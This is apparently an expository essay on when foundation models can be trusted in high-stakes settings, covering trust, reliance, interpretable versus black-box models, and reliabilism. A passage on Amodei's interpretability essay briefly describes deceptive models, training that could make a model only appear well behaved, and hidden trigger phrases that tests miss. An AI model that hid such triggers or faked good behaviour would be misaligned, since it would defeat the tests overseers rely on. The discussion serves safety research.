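# When large AI models can be trusted with high-stakes decisions

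## What trust in a model means and when it is warranted

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for many specific applications. Hospitals, courts, public agencies and companies now use these models in decisions where an error can damage someone's health, take away their liberty or lose them money. Whether they should depends on what would justify trusting a model, and people who disagree about that often mean different things by "trust".

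### What is new about foundation models

Earlier debates about trust in medical AI concerned simpler systems. A classifier that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, for example, always takes a chest X-ray as input and outputs a probability. It has one use, and a hospital can run the same version for years. The hospital can measure its accuracy by testing it on a few thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and counting the errors. It is clear what counts as an error, though the count can still mislead if, for instance, the test patients were younger than the hospital's own.

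With a foundation model this is much less clear. The input can be anything a person can type or upload, from a half-remembered list of symptoms to a 200-page contract. The output is usually free text, which can give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that answers from language models (foundation models that produce text) are often partly correct, and that some concern questions with no agreed right answer. They add that the breadth of these models can create an illusion of universal competence, since someone who has seen a model do well on ten tasks will tend to expect the same on the eleventh. Developers also release new versions every few months, sometimes without changing the interface, and a test result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

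In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues warned that every application inherits the flaws of its underlying model, so a triage tool and a billing tool from different companies may fail for the same reason if they are built on the same model. They also wrote that nobody clearly understood how foundation models work, when they fail or what they can do. Much of the present dispute is about how far that is still true.

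A setting is high-stakes when a wrong output can cause serious or irreversible harm to someone. The stakes depend on how a model is used, since the same model can draft a birthday message or a treatment plan. A doctor might ask a model how to treat a patient, receive an unsafe plan and follow it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a case in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six decisions that did not exist, all generated by a language model. A client's claim may rest on the cases cited in a brief. The lawyers could have caught the error by looking up the six cases. In both examples, a professional acts on the output, but much of the harm falls on a patient or client who may never have seen it.

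### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on a model's output, whatever one believes about the model. Trust is believing that the model will do what it is supposed to do, and accepting the risk that it will not. Trustworthiness is the model's actual ability to do what it is supposed to do. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make similar distinctions in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, treating trust as an attitude of the person, reliance as a decision or action, and trustworthiness as a property of the system. They complain that researchers often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

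The three come apart in practice. A doctor on an understaffed ward may rely on a model she does not trust, because the alternative is no second opinion at all. In a review of the psychological literature, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which people reported trusting an AI system and then did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study with the opposite pattern, in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about as much after hearing from either. A survey of trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do, and a poorer one to whether the system deserves it. (Some philosophers hold that trust makes sense only between people, because a machine has no good will to betray. The thin notion of trust above does not depend on how that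 dispute comes out.)

### The account of Jacovi and colleagues

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) links the attitude to the property by explaining when a person's trust is the right response to what the model can do. It begins with a basic definition from the study of trust between people, in which to trust someone is to expect that they will serve one's interests and to accept being vulnerable to what they do.

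Under this definition, trust requires the user to be vulnerable, meaning that they see some outcome as both possible and bad for them. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because the score could be wrong and the applicant could default. Someone who already knows the answer and asks a model out of curiosity is not, so the question of trust does not arise. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust. They judged that only two or three of seven text datasets commonly used in research on explanations involved both considerable effort for a person and a bad outcome if the model failed.

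The next step is to say what the user trusts the model to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, a specific behaviour that the user expects from the model in a stated context. A contract might require the model to be accurate, to protect private data, or to treat people of different races alike.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. In their example, two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. One guesses at random. The other, to use invented numbers, is right for 90 in 100 adults and 10 in 100 children, in a hospital that sees equal numbers of both. A doctor who knows this pattern can use the second model for adults and ignore it for children.

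On this view, a sentence such as "doctors trust GPT" is incomplete. A complete version would be that doctors trust this version of GPT to list every drug in a discharge letter written in English. A hospital could have excellent grounds for that trust but none for trusting the same model to propose a safe dose for a child with kidney disease. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman on his word processor, which he trusted with simple documents but expected to crash on long ones. After every software upgrade, his trust in many of its functions became "tentative and skeptical". They chose the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer, and urge developers to state which contracts their models meet. This is harder for a foundation model than for a classifier, because users keep finding uses that the developer never considered.

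A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the user's trust. Otherwise, the trust is unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can pay for both a good model and a good interface, so the two tend to go together, and a user may come to trust the model because the screen looks professional. That trust is unwarranted because the interface does nothing to make the predictions accurate, and the user would trust a worse model behind the same screen just as much. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

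Under this definition, trust based on the polished screen is unwarranted even if the model behind it is excellent and nothing goes wrong. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, presents a simpler two-by-two table in which trusting a trustworthy model counts as warranted trust, but adds that the model's trustworthiness must cause the trust. The stricter reading is more useful here because trust that rests on the interface will carry over to the next version of the model, whether that version is better or worse, and foundation models change often.

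Jacovi and colleagues treat distrust as a belief that the model will fail, which is more than a lack of belief that it will succeed. Like trust, distrust can be warranted or unwarranted, and it is warranted when the model's real shortcomings cause it. A doctor who learns that a model mishandles children's doses and stops asking it about them has warranted distrust in one contract. The doctor can still trust the model in others, which makes an imperfect model usable.

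The causal definition of warranted trust is harder to apply to foundation models. Sociologists usually judge whether trust was justified by whether the trusted party betrayed it. Jacovi and colleagues prefer their causal definition partly because, they argue, an AI system's capabilities are well-defined in a way that a person's are not. That is plausible for a pneumonia classifier, but much less so for a model whose developers discover its abilities after training. The definition still describes what warranted trust in such a model would be, but it may be very hard to establish whether anyone has it.

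### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a model's trustworthiness can cause trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning process. They compare it to trusting a doctor who cites respected studies to support a recommendation. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for rigorous examinations.

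Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model actually reached its output and to find that this process matches their prior idea of good reasoning on the task. An explanation alone guarantees neither. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist medical task without knowing whether the branches are sensible. An expert can approve of a well-written rationale that has little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. The user needs to understand only the parts of the process that matter to them. For example, someone who cares only that a decision does not depend on the number of commas in a document needs to know only whether it does.

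Requiring a model's reasoning to match the user's idea of good reasoning is only as good a test as that idea. A doctor with an outdated view of a disease will find outdated reasoning reassuring. Jacovi and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the user's idea matters only so far as it helps uphold the contract, but the user may be unable to tell whether it does. Users may also not examine the reasoning closely. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

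Extrinsic trust requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues consider an evaluation trustworthy if only a model capable of keeping the contract could pass it. They discuss three kinds of evidence. An expert can examine the model and report to others, who must then decide whether to trust the expert. Records from actual use are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which cases come up, and the right answer may never become known. Test sets let a researcher check a particular contract, such as equal accuracy across races, but the test cases may differ from those the model will handle in use.

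Evidence from data also rests on assumptions. The data must represent the cases that matter, conditions must not shift much afterwards, and the score must measure the contract itself. The last assumption is easy to overlook. A high mark on multiple-choice medical questions is evidence of medical knowledge, but only weak evidence that a model will list every drug in a discharge letter. Fairness is harder still to measure because it has several formal definitions. Jacovi and colleagues note that each captures a different aspect of the social requirement and that no system can satisfy them all.

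### A test for warranted trust

Because the definition is causal, it suggests an experiment. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, changing how trustworthy the model actually is, and measuring trust again. The model could be changed by, for example, handicapping it or improving its predictions. The amount by which users' trust changes indicates how far it was warranted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospital wards use a model to draft medication lists from discharge letters. The model produces a complete and correct list for 95 letters in 100, and doctors on both wards rate their trust in it at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then switch to a degraded version that is right for only 70 letters in 100, and leave the screen unchanged. After two weeks, the doctors on Ward A, who regularly compare drafts with the letters, rate their trust at 50. The doctors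 on Ward B, who like the software and have no time to compare, rate it at 77. Trust fell by 30 points on Ward A and 3 on Ward B, so Ward A's trust depended much more on the model's quality. A survey taken only before the switch would not have shown this difference.

The test can show that trust depends on quality, but not whether a rating of 80 is warranted for a model that is right for 95 letters in 100. Other events during the two weeks could also change the ratings, so the researchers would want a third ward where the model stayed the same.

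More seriously, no hospital should give a deliberately worsened model to doctors who are treating patients. Researchers could use old letters instead, but then no patient would be at risk, and without risk there is no trust to measure. Miller suggests replacing real stakes with small bonus payments for good performance, but cautions against treating the results as evidence about high-stakes decisions. Miller still insists that researchers vary the model's quality, for instance by adding random errors to its answers. If they don't know how good the model is, they can't tell whether an explanation that raises people's trust in it is helpful or harmful.

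People's trust seems to respond to a model's quality sometimes, but not reliably. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports an experiment in which people bet on a system's answers. They bet less after it had been confidently wrong, and more such errors lowered their trust further until it levelled off. In a 2019 experiment cited by Jacovi and colleagues, however, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues concluded that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust in a model whose mathematics they partly understand.

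### Too much reliance and too little

Warranted trust concerns what people believe about a model, but the harm in a hospital or a court comes from what they do, so researchers also define terms for reliance. Overreliance is following a model when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found no agreed way of measuring appropriate reliance. It also argues that trust ratings are not a substitute, because they do not show whether people accepted the right advice and rejected the wrong advice.

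Suppose that a model gives advice on 100 cases, each with one right answer, and is right in 90. A doctor who accepts all of its advice gets 90 cases right and overrelies on the model in the other ten. A more careful colleague underrelies on the model in six cases, where she rejects a right answer, and overrelies on it in three, where she accepts a wrong one. She rejects the other seven wrong answers and finds the right one in four of those cases. She is far better than the first doctor at spotting bad advice, but she gets only 88 cases right. Raees and Papangelis would not call the first doctor's reliance appropriate, despite his slightly better results, because he merely complies with an accurate system.

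Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each act of reliance by how it turned out. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the system is surely acting sensibly, yet if the system errs, the definition classes the decision as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than that person would. The usual definition suits experiments, where the researcher knows the answers, but theirs better fits doctors and judges, who have to decide without knowing them. Their definition does require a well-founded expectation of how the model will perform on the case at hand, and the main disagreement is about where that expectation could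 come from.

There are four main views on when to trust a model with serious decisions. The first is that someone must understand how the model reaches its outputs. The second is that a strong enough record of reliability is sufficient, whether or not anyone can explain it. The third is that trust belongs with the people and institutions accountable for the model's errors, and the model is only their tool. The fourth is that users should judge each answer separately, by checking it or weighing the evidence offered for it, and rely little on trust in the model as a whole.

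## The view that trust requires understanding how a model works

People who hold this view think it wrong to stake someone's health or liberty on a process that nobody can follow. They argue that a hospital that knows only that a model is usually right can't predict when the model will be wrong, or tell whether its reasons for being right will still hold next year. The hospital needs what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how the model reasons. Defenders of the view work in machine learning, medical ethics and AI safety, and they disagree about how much understanding is enough and who needs to have it.

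### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who has worked on predictive models for healthcare, criminal justice and New York City's electricity grid. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or is secret because a company owns it. An interpretable model is restricted to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. What counts as interpretable varies by field.

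Many researchers would keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, so an explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell which group their case falls into.

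An explanation can also match a black box's outputs and still misdescribe how it reaches them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS may combine them in ways that a simple model cannot capture. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

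Rudin also calls it a myth that a model must be complicated to be accurate, especially for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. Her main example is a set of three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

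The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make a typing error. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also easily see that the three rules ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS also ignores it, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin also has a reason to expect simple, accurate models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models usually come close to the best accuracy. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a likely explanation of her experience and does not claim that it holds for every dataset.

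Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but her rule would allow one if no interpretable model performed as well.

That exception covers most of what people do with foundation models. No short list of rules can summarise a discharge letter or draft a legal brief. Rudin's evidence beyond tabular data came from image classifiers with much narrower tasks, such as identifying a bird by comparing its head and feathers with stored examples. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, points out that it is unclear what Rudin's approach implies when black boxes perform far better than interpretable models. Some researchers are trying to close that performance gap, as in *Scaling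 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

The rest of her argument does apply to language models. A language model's written explanation of its answer may also not match the computation that produced the answer. Her proposed rule would still apply when someone uses a foundation model for a task that a simple model can do. A court that asked a chatbot to estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest would have to show that the chatbot did better than a three-rule model.

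### The pneumonia case

A medical project from the 1990s is the standard example of what people can learn by reading a model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described it in 2015. Researchers from several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

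The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

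The team inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern because it was trained on the same data, though nobody saw this rule inside the network. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially intensive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix the problem by changing one number.

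An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the flaw. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated them as low risk. Caruana (2022) concludes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that high accuracy is not enough, because a model can score well on a test by predicting the wrong thing.

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that did not sacrifice accuracy. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

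score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one point would raise that risk to about 23%. Each contribution is a graph that a doctor can inspect and redraw. On data from 14,199 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. Nobody had noticed these last two patterns in the original project, and the researchers suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

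The philosopher Alex John London, who argues that proven accuracy should usually count for more than explanation, draws a different lesson from the case. The data recorded how likely patients were to die given normal hospital care, and the low score for asthma patients was a correct prediction of that. The mistake was to use the score to judge who would be in danger without that care. London thinks the remedy is to work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model on exactly those decisions, and forbid other uses. He adds that even a readable model can mislead, since people may take its associations for causes.

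Caruana (2017) had already accepted much of this in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. An insurer forecasting deaths should want the model to keep its asthma pattern, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. Caruana sees this as a reason to look inside the model, because people need to know what it has learned before they can judge whether it suits their purpose.

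London is right that someone who thought hard about the data could have foreseen the problem without reading any model. But the team discovered it only when the rule appeared, and the patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unnoticed for about twenty years. London's remedy of testing the actual decision would also mean sending some patients home on the model's advice, whereas reading the rules exposed the danger before anyone was harmed. However, the asthma rule stood out because doctors knew it was medically absurd, and they might have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible.

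Language models can now write the code for such risk models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from child welfare, healthcare and employment in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, as intensive care did for asthma patients. The most advanced models appeared to need only a fairly simple description of how the decisions affected the outcomes to predict the right thing. That should help a team that already understands its data, but the pneumonia team could not have written the description until it had seen the rule.

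Reading a whole model also becomes impractical long before it reaches the size of a foundation model. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same type, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients.

### Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard on accuracy and outcomes

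London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models can lead to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may also lead to deaths. They accept that doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands, and they do not want to ban black-box models. They give three reasons for sometimes choosing a less accurate model that doctors can understand.

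Their first reason is that doctors do not always want maximum accuracy. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. If doctors avoid black boxes because they dislike them, patients gain nothing from the extra accuracy, so developers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if that dislike is mere prejudice.

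Hatherley and colleagues also argue that the dislike of black-box models may be justified, because patients benefit from what doctors do with a model's output. They cite research in which people rejected good advice from an algorithm, especially when they could not see how it worked. As an invented example, suppose doctors alone are right in 80 of 100 cases, a black box in 95 and an interpretable model in 90. If doctors follow the black box in 40% of cases and the interpretable model in 80%, regardless of difficulty, they will be right in 86 cases with the black box and 88 with the interpretable model.

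Finally, they cite Rudin's evidence that hospitals may not have to give up accuracy at all.

The second argument depends on how doctors behave. If they followed both models equally often, the black box would produce better results. People may also be less hesitant to follow a foundation model, which writes fluently and will give reasons for any answer on request, so the greater danger may be that they rely on it too much.

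Hatherley and colleagues doubted that after-the-fact explanations could solve the problem, because such explanations are approximate and often incomplete. Hatherley has since defended them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that even an approximate explanation can give users a working understanding of how a system works, make doctors more accurate when they use the system, and help them justify their decisions.

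### Ferrario and Loi on trust and monitoring

Rudin objects that explanations can be inaccurate. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) raises a problem that would remain even if explanations were accurate. On their account, to trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring, so a doctor who double-checks every output relies on the model but hardly trusts it. In the best form of trust, the doctor monitors the model less because of a justified belief that it is trustworthy.

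On this view, explainability fosters trust in an AI system if and only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads people to monitor the system less.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations are unlikely to meet this condition for a doctor who uses a medical AI system. Developers can measure a system's reliability without explaining it. Explanations may help them find and fix errors, but developers still have to test the improved system, and the test results, rather than the explanations, then justify the doctor's trust. A doctor who studies the explanation of a suspicious output is also monitoring the system more closely.

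Their conclusion changes when a patient is trusting a doctor and an AI system working together. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate than she is on average, so she hesitates to overrule it. She then looks at a map of the pixels that most influenced its answer, sees that they lie far from the lesion, and follows her own judgement. The explanation has made the doctor and the system more reliable together, so the patient has more reason to trust them. Public trust in medical AI therefore requires confidence that doctors won't rely on it completely.

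The example assumes that the map is accurate and that doctors can use it to tell good advice from bad, and both are open questions. The argument about monitoring is also weaker for a model that people can read in full, because understanding such a model justifies less monitoring. Anyone can see that Rudin's three rules do not mention race, so nobody needs to keep checking whether they do.

### Amodei on behaviour that nobody has tested

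In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, makes a version of the argument about foundation models. He writes that ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to. Developers of foundation models set the conditions for training, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from it, much as a gardener chooses the soil and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei concludes that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out.

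Tests show only what a model did with the inputs someone tried, and a foundation model accepts any text. Two models that approve payments could behave identically in a million tests, even if one of them would approve any payment, however large, when the request contained a certain phrase that no test included. Examining the models' mechanisms might reveal this difference. Amodei gives a real example: tricks that get around a model's safeguards can be discovered only by trying them. He argues that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few errors could do great harm.

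Tests would be even less informative if a model were deceptive. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. Training might also teach a model to appear well behaved. He therefore wants interpretability to serve as an independent check. To keep it independent, developers would have to avoid training a model on the check's results.

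The difficulty with untested cases also affects the tools for examining models. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and other teams searched for it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it is a test of the tools on a flaw that researchers chose, and it leaves open whether they would find a flaw that nobody had imagined. Trust in a model that rests on such tools would still depend on the tools' record of reliability. The tools were also far from complete. Amodei reported that Anthropic had identified over 30 million concepts in one mid-sized model and thought that even a small model might contain a billion. (Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it hoped that interpretability would give it an advantage in industries that value explanations.)

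### Whether understanding is necessary, sufficient or useful

None of these authors claims that understanding a model is enough to justify trusting it. Rudin's three rules are a counterexample. Anyone can understand them completely and see that they predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record. A judge who understands this has a good reason not to jail a teenager based on them.

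Caruana comes closest to claiming that understanding is necessary, at least in medicine, where he wants people to understand and correct a model before using it on patients. Rudin would allow a black box where no interpretable model performs as well. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful future systems work, but he treats interpretability as one of several safeguards and thinks partial progress helps.

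Hatherley and colleagues argue that the benefit of understanding how a model works can outweigh some loss of accuracy. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring consider even approximate explanations useful. Ferrario and Loi state that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify monitoring a model less, though they think it can help a doctor catch errors.

The general claim that trust requires understanding is hard to defend. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good evidence that it relieved pain. The claim that understanding is useful is much easier to defend, but partial understanding can justify distrust more easily than trust. One bad rule was enough to keep the neural network from being used on pneumonia patients, whereas trusting it on the same basis would have required knowing that it contained no other bad rules. The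 same asymmetry applies to partial understanding of a foundation model.

How much understanding trust requires also depends on the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do. If a hospital trusts a model to list every drug in a discharge letter, a pharmacist can check the list against the letter without knowing how the model produced it. If a bank trusts a model not to hold an applicant's race against them, the contract is about how the model decides. The bank could change the stated race on an application and run it again, but a model that inferred race from the address might pass that test. Some understanding of the process is nearly essential for a contract like the bank's, and it is much easier to get from a short list of rules than from a foundation model.

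## The view that proven reliability is enough

People who hold this view think that knowing how often a model is right usually matters more than knowing how it works. They argue that if a model has performed better than the alternatives in careful tests, a hospital may rely on it even if nobody can explain its answers.

### London's argument from medicine

London made this case for medicine in 2019. He starts from the expectation that experts can explain themselves. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will hold because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often know far fewer, as with aspirin and lithium. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. They also adjust treatments for patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials, using judgement they may be unable to explain. London concludes that an opaque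 model is not so different from ordinary medical practice, and that its accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's intuition.

He also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because the high-risk participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and a higher death rate.

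London therefore thinks that testing a treatment or a model matters more than explaining it, and that choosing a less accurate system harms patients. Consider a hypothetical screening programme in which 100 people have cancer. An opaque model finds 95 of them and a readable model finds 90, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable model will miss five more cancers. London accepts that other benefits might outweigh such a loss, but he wants concrete evidence of them.

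The mastectomy example is strongest against people who would accept an explanation in place of a test. Rudin and Caruana want to read a model as well as test it, so London's argument challenges their view mainly when the readable model is less accurate.

London also limits his conclusion to fields in which people know too little about causes, and he sets conditions that a high score on a medical exam would not satisfy. Regulators should limit each system to specific tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and look for circumstances in which its accuracy drops. Before doctors use it, researchers should compare it with standard care in trials that follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals should then keep checking its accuracy as medical practice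 changes.

### Computational reliabilism

London mainly discusses what hospitals and regulators should do. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, offers a reason why a system's reliability could justify believing its answers. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who recognises a friend's face is justified in believing who it is, even if she cannot say how she recognises it.

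Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea to computer simulations in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine. They imagine an opaque system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that dose-AI's reliability justifies doctors in believing that a dose is right, even though they cannot follow its calculations.

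Evidence of reliability comes from indicators that do not require looking inside the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma adopt four such indicators from work on simulations. The examples below are invented and concern a language model that lists the drugs in discharge letters.

- Verification compares outputs with known solutions, and validation compares them with data from the world. A team could test the model on made-up letters whose drugs it knows, then on real letters that pharmacists have checked.
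- Robustness analysis looks for results that depend on incidental features of a model. The team could reorder the paragraphs of a letter and see whether the list changes.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations records which methods have worked. The team might require the model to quote the line naming each drug because this had reduced errors in earlier projects.
- Expert knowledge includes the judgement of people who know the subject. Pharmacists could decide which letters are difficult and which mistakes matter.

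In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) expands the list and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it achieved an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not a fluke. Durán replies that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to research on either.

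For this reason, Durán's indicators include fit with established science and criticism by other researchers. Including these makes the position more plausible but also brings it closer to the view that trust requires understanding, because someone must understand crime well enough to see what is wrong with the classifier, even if nobody has to understand the network.

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. This definition is too weak for dose-AI, because a system that calculates the right dose for 999 patients and gives the next one a tenfold overdose would meet it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys similarly argues that extreme errors, however rare, affect how reliable we should judge an algorithm to be. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) defends reliabilism against this objection. However philosophers define reliability,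 a hospital has to consider how bad the errors are as well as how many there are.

Other philosophers reject reliabilism itself. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that what causes a belief is distinct from what justifies it, and defends the older view that a justified believer must have access to the reasons for the belief. But even if a reliable model could justify a doctor's belief without her knowing that it was reliable, a hospital would still need evidence of reliability to choose the model.

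### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot remove opacity. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to classify skin lesions, and engineers add a second program that explains each answer with a heat map. A doctor who relies on the map needs a reason to believe that it shows what the model did. But she can't follow the second program either, and it may ignore variables that mattered. A third program to explain the second would raise the same question. Durán and Jongsma conclude that such tools only move the opacity from one algorithm to another.

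The regress can stop if someone tests the explanation. Researchers could cover the pixels that the map highlights and see whether the classification changes. The doctor would then trust the map because it had passed tests, so her trust would rest on reliability. This supports Durán and Jongsma, at least for explanations that a separate program produces. The argument does not affect Rudin's three rules, because people can read the model itself. Explanations can still be useful, and Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators.

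### Objections and replies

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed an apparent inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's position. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) repeat that their account is an alternative to transparency and does not require opening the algorithm. They do not explain why they called transparency necessary, and their position is more coherent without that claim.

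Véliz and colleagues also worry about people who trust algorithms too much. They suggest that doctors might be less complacent if they could retrace a recommendation, but they leave open whether black boxes make complacency more likely. Durán and Jongsma reply that medical AI should be assessed together with the people who use it. In their view, doctors need not be programmers, but they should understand the quality of the input data, judge whether an output is reasonable, and watch for a decline in their own skills. These are demanding requirements for a doctor who uses the system because it may be more accurate than she is.

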